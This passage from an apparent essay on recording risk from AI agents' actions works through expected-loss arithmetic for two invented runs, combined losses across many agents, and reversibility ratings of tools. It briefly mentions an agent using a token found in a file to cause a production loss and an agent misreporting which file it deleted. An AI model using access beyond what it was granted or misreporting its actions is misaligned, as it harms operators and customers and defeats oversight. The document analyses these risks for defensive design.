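Some losses depend on several agents acting together. Every agent in the simulation obeyed its limit of $50,000 per purchase, but when a price alert led many of them to buy at once, their combined loss averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, it reached 48 times that amount. A record of each run would show only an acceptable loss, so a company whose agents respond to the same events also needs to record their combined loss.

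It matters to record who bears the loss because they may not control the agent. PocketOS chose the agent and the token, but its customers lost a working day. If an operator would pay only $5,000 of a $1 million loss, it has little financial reason to buy better backups. A record that includes only the operator's share would understate the risk by leaving out the other $995,000.

### Two invented runs

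These entries can change how two runs rank. Suppose run A lasts eight hours and makes 5,000 tool calls in a disposable copy of a project, where the worst possible loss is $500 of wasted work. Run B lasts five minutes and makes 20 calls on a production system, where the worst possible loss is $1 million. In both runs, each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive error.

Assume for simplicity that any destructive error causes the worst loss, and that further errors add nothing. With the formula for repeated chances, the expected loss is

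(1 − (1 − p)^n) × M

where p is the chance of a destructive error per call, n is the number of calls and M is the worst loss for the whole run.

| | Run A | Run B | Run B with an undo window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | 8 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Tool calls | 5,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a destructive error | 39% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Worst loss | $500 | $1 million | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $197 | $2,000 | $10 |

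Run A is far more likely to go wrong, but run B has about ten times the expected loss. If the company adds an undo window that cuts run B's worst loss to $5,000, run B's expected loss falls to about $10, which is less than run A's, even though neither run's length has changed.

The result depends on the agents having equal error rates. If run B's rate were 1 in 100,000, its expected loss without the undo window would be $200, almost the same as run A's. The rate could be that low if the agent worked more carefully on production, or if its software blocked some dangerous commands. Raising run A's error rate would matter much less, because that run can lose at most $500.

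With the undo window, run B would have the higher expected loss again only if its error rate rose to about 1 in 500, or 20 times run A's. A difference that large is possible, since changing the agents' software and instructions could produce a larger one in OpenAI's experiments. A company shouldn't assume that an error rate from one environment applies in another.

Undoing run B's error also depends on someone noticing it in time. If there is a 1% chance that nobody does and the full $1 million is lost, the expected loss rises from $10 to about $30. If that chance is above roughly 9%, run B again has a higher expected loss than run A. Detection time can therefore matter as much as having a backup.

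The record should include the worst loss as well as the expected loss, because expected loss isn't always the right basis for a decision. Without the undo window, run B would probably cost nothing, but it would have a 1 in 500 chance of costing $1 million. A large company might accept that risk, but the loss could bankrupt a small one.

### Reach that nobody can list

An operator can list an agent's own credentials but may not know about a token in an old file or about a server that passes requests to the internet. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that their own proposal has this problem, because the service that issues permissions can count only those it has issued, and the agent may find others.

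*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues more optimistically that software can work out the permissions an agent needs when its task arrives, because the task is given as text. The agent then can't misuse a credential that the system doesn't provide. This would help with access that the operator grants deliberately, but it wouldn't have protected PocketOS unless the company had also removed Crane's token from the files the agent could read.

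An incomplete list is still better than an empty entry. Before the run starts, an operator can search the agent's environment for tokens, then describe its list as a minimum and say which connections it hasn't checked. At OpenAI, such a list would at least have drawn attention to the package server.

### Systems that the provider can't see

A company that supplies an AI model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, can time its agent's run but usually can't see its customers' backups, permissions or contracts, so expecting it to estimate the damage from every mistaken deletion would be unreasonable. The customer knows more about the consequences, and the service that carries out the action knows more about how long it can be reversed, so each would have to supply part of the record.

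MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, although the standard includes a warning against trusting labels from an unknown source. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed from their draft ratings, though some of the differences could be errors in the draft. But the labels can't show who can reverse an action, what reversing it would cost or how long they have. A service such as Railway could add that information once for all its customers.

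The service should also supply the result of each action. Cuneo and colleagues recommend recording what an agent attempted separately from what the system carried out, and keeping the agent's account apart from the system's record. An agent may attempt a deletion that the service refuses, or report that it deleted a test file when it deleted a live one.

### Scores that people disagree about

Ratings of reversibility and severity require judgement. Shaad Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft classes in his own paper and agreed with only 75. He chose a higher class for 67 tools and a lower one for six. AI had suggested most of his ratings, so this wasn't an independent test, but the disagreements show how much the definitions leave to interpretation. For instance, reviewers have to decide whether a notification to an outsider makes an otherwise reversible change irreversible.

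Clearer rules can help people agree. In OverAct, two people used a strict rule to decide separately which tools each request required, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. But tools were easier to count than harm, and people following the same rule can agree on a wrong answer.

Severity is easier to check when it is recorded in hours and dollars than as a score from 1 to 5. If a company says it can restore a database within four hours, someone can test that claim. Reviewers may still disagree about the largest plausible loss, but they can compare their assumptions about refunds, downtime and the number of customers affected.

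The estimates often don't need to be precise. Without an undo window, run B has a higher expected loss than run A if its worst loss exceeds about $98,500. Reviewers who disagree about whether that loss would be $300,000 or $3 million would still agree that run B needs more protection.
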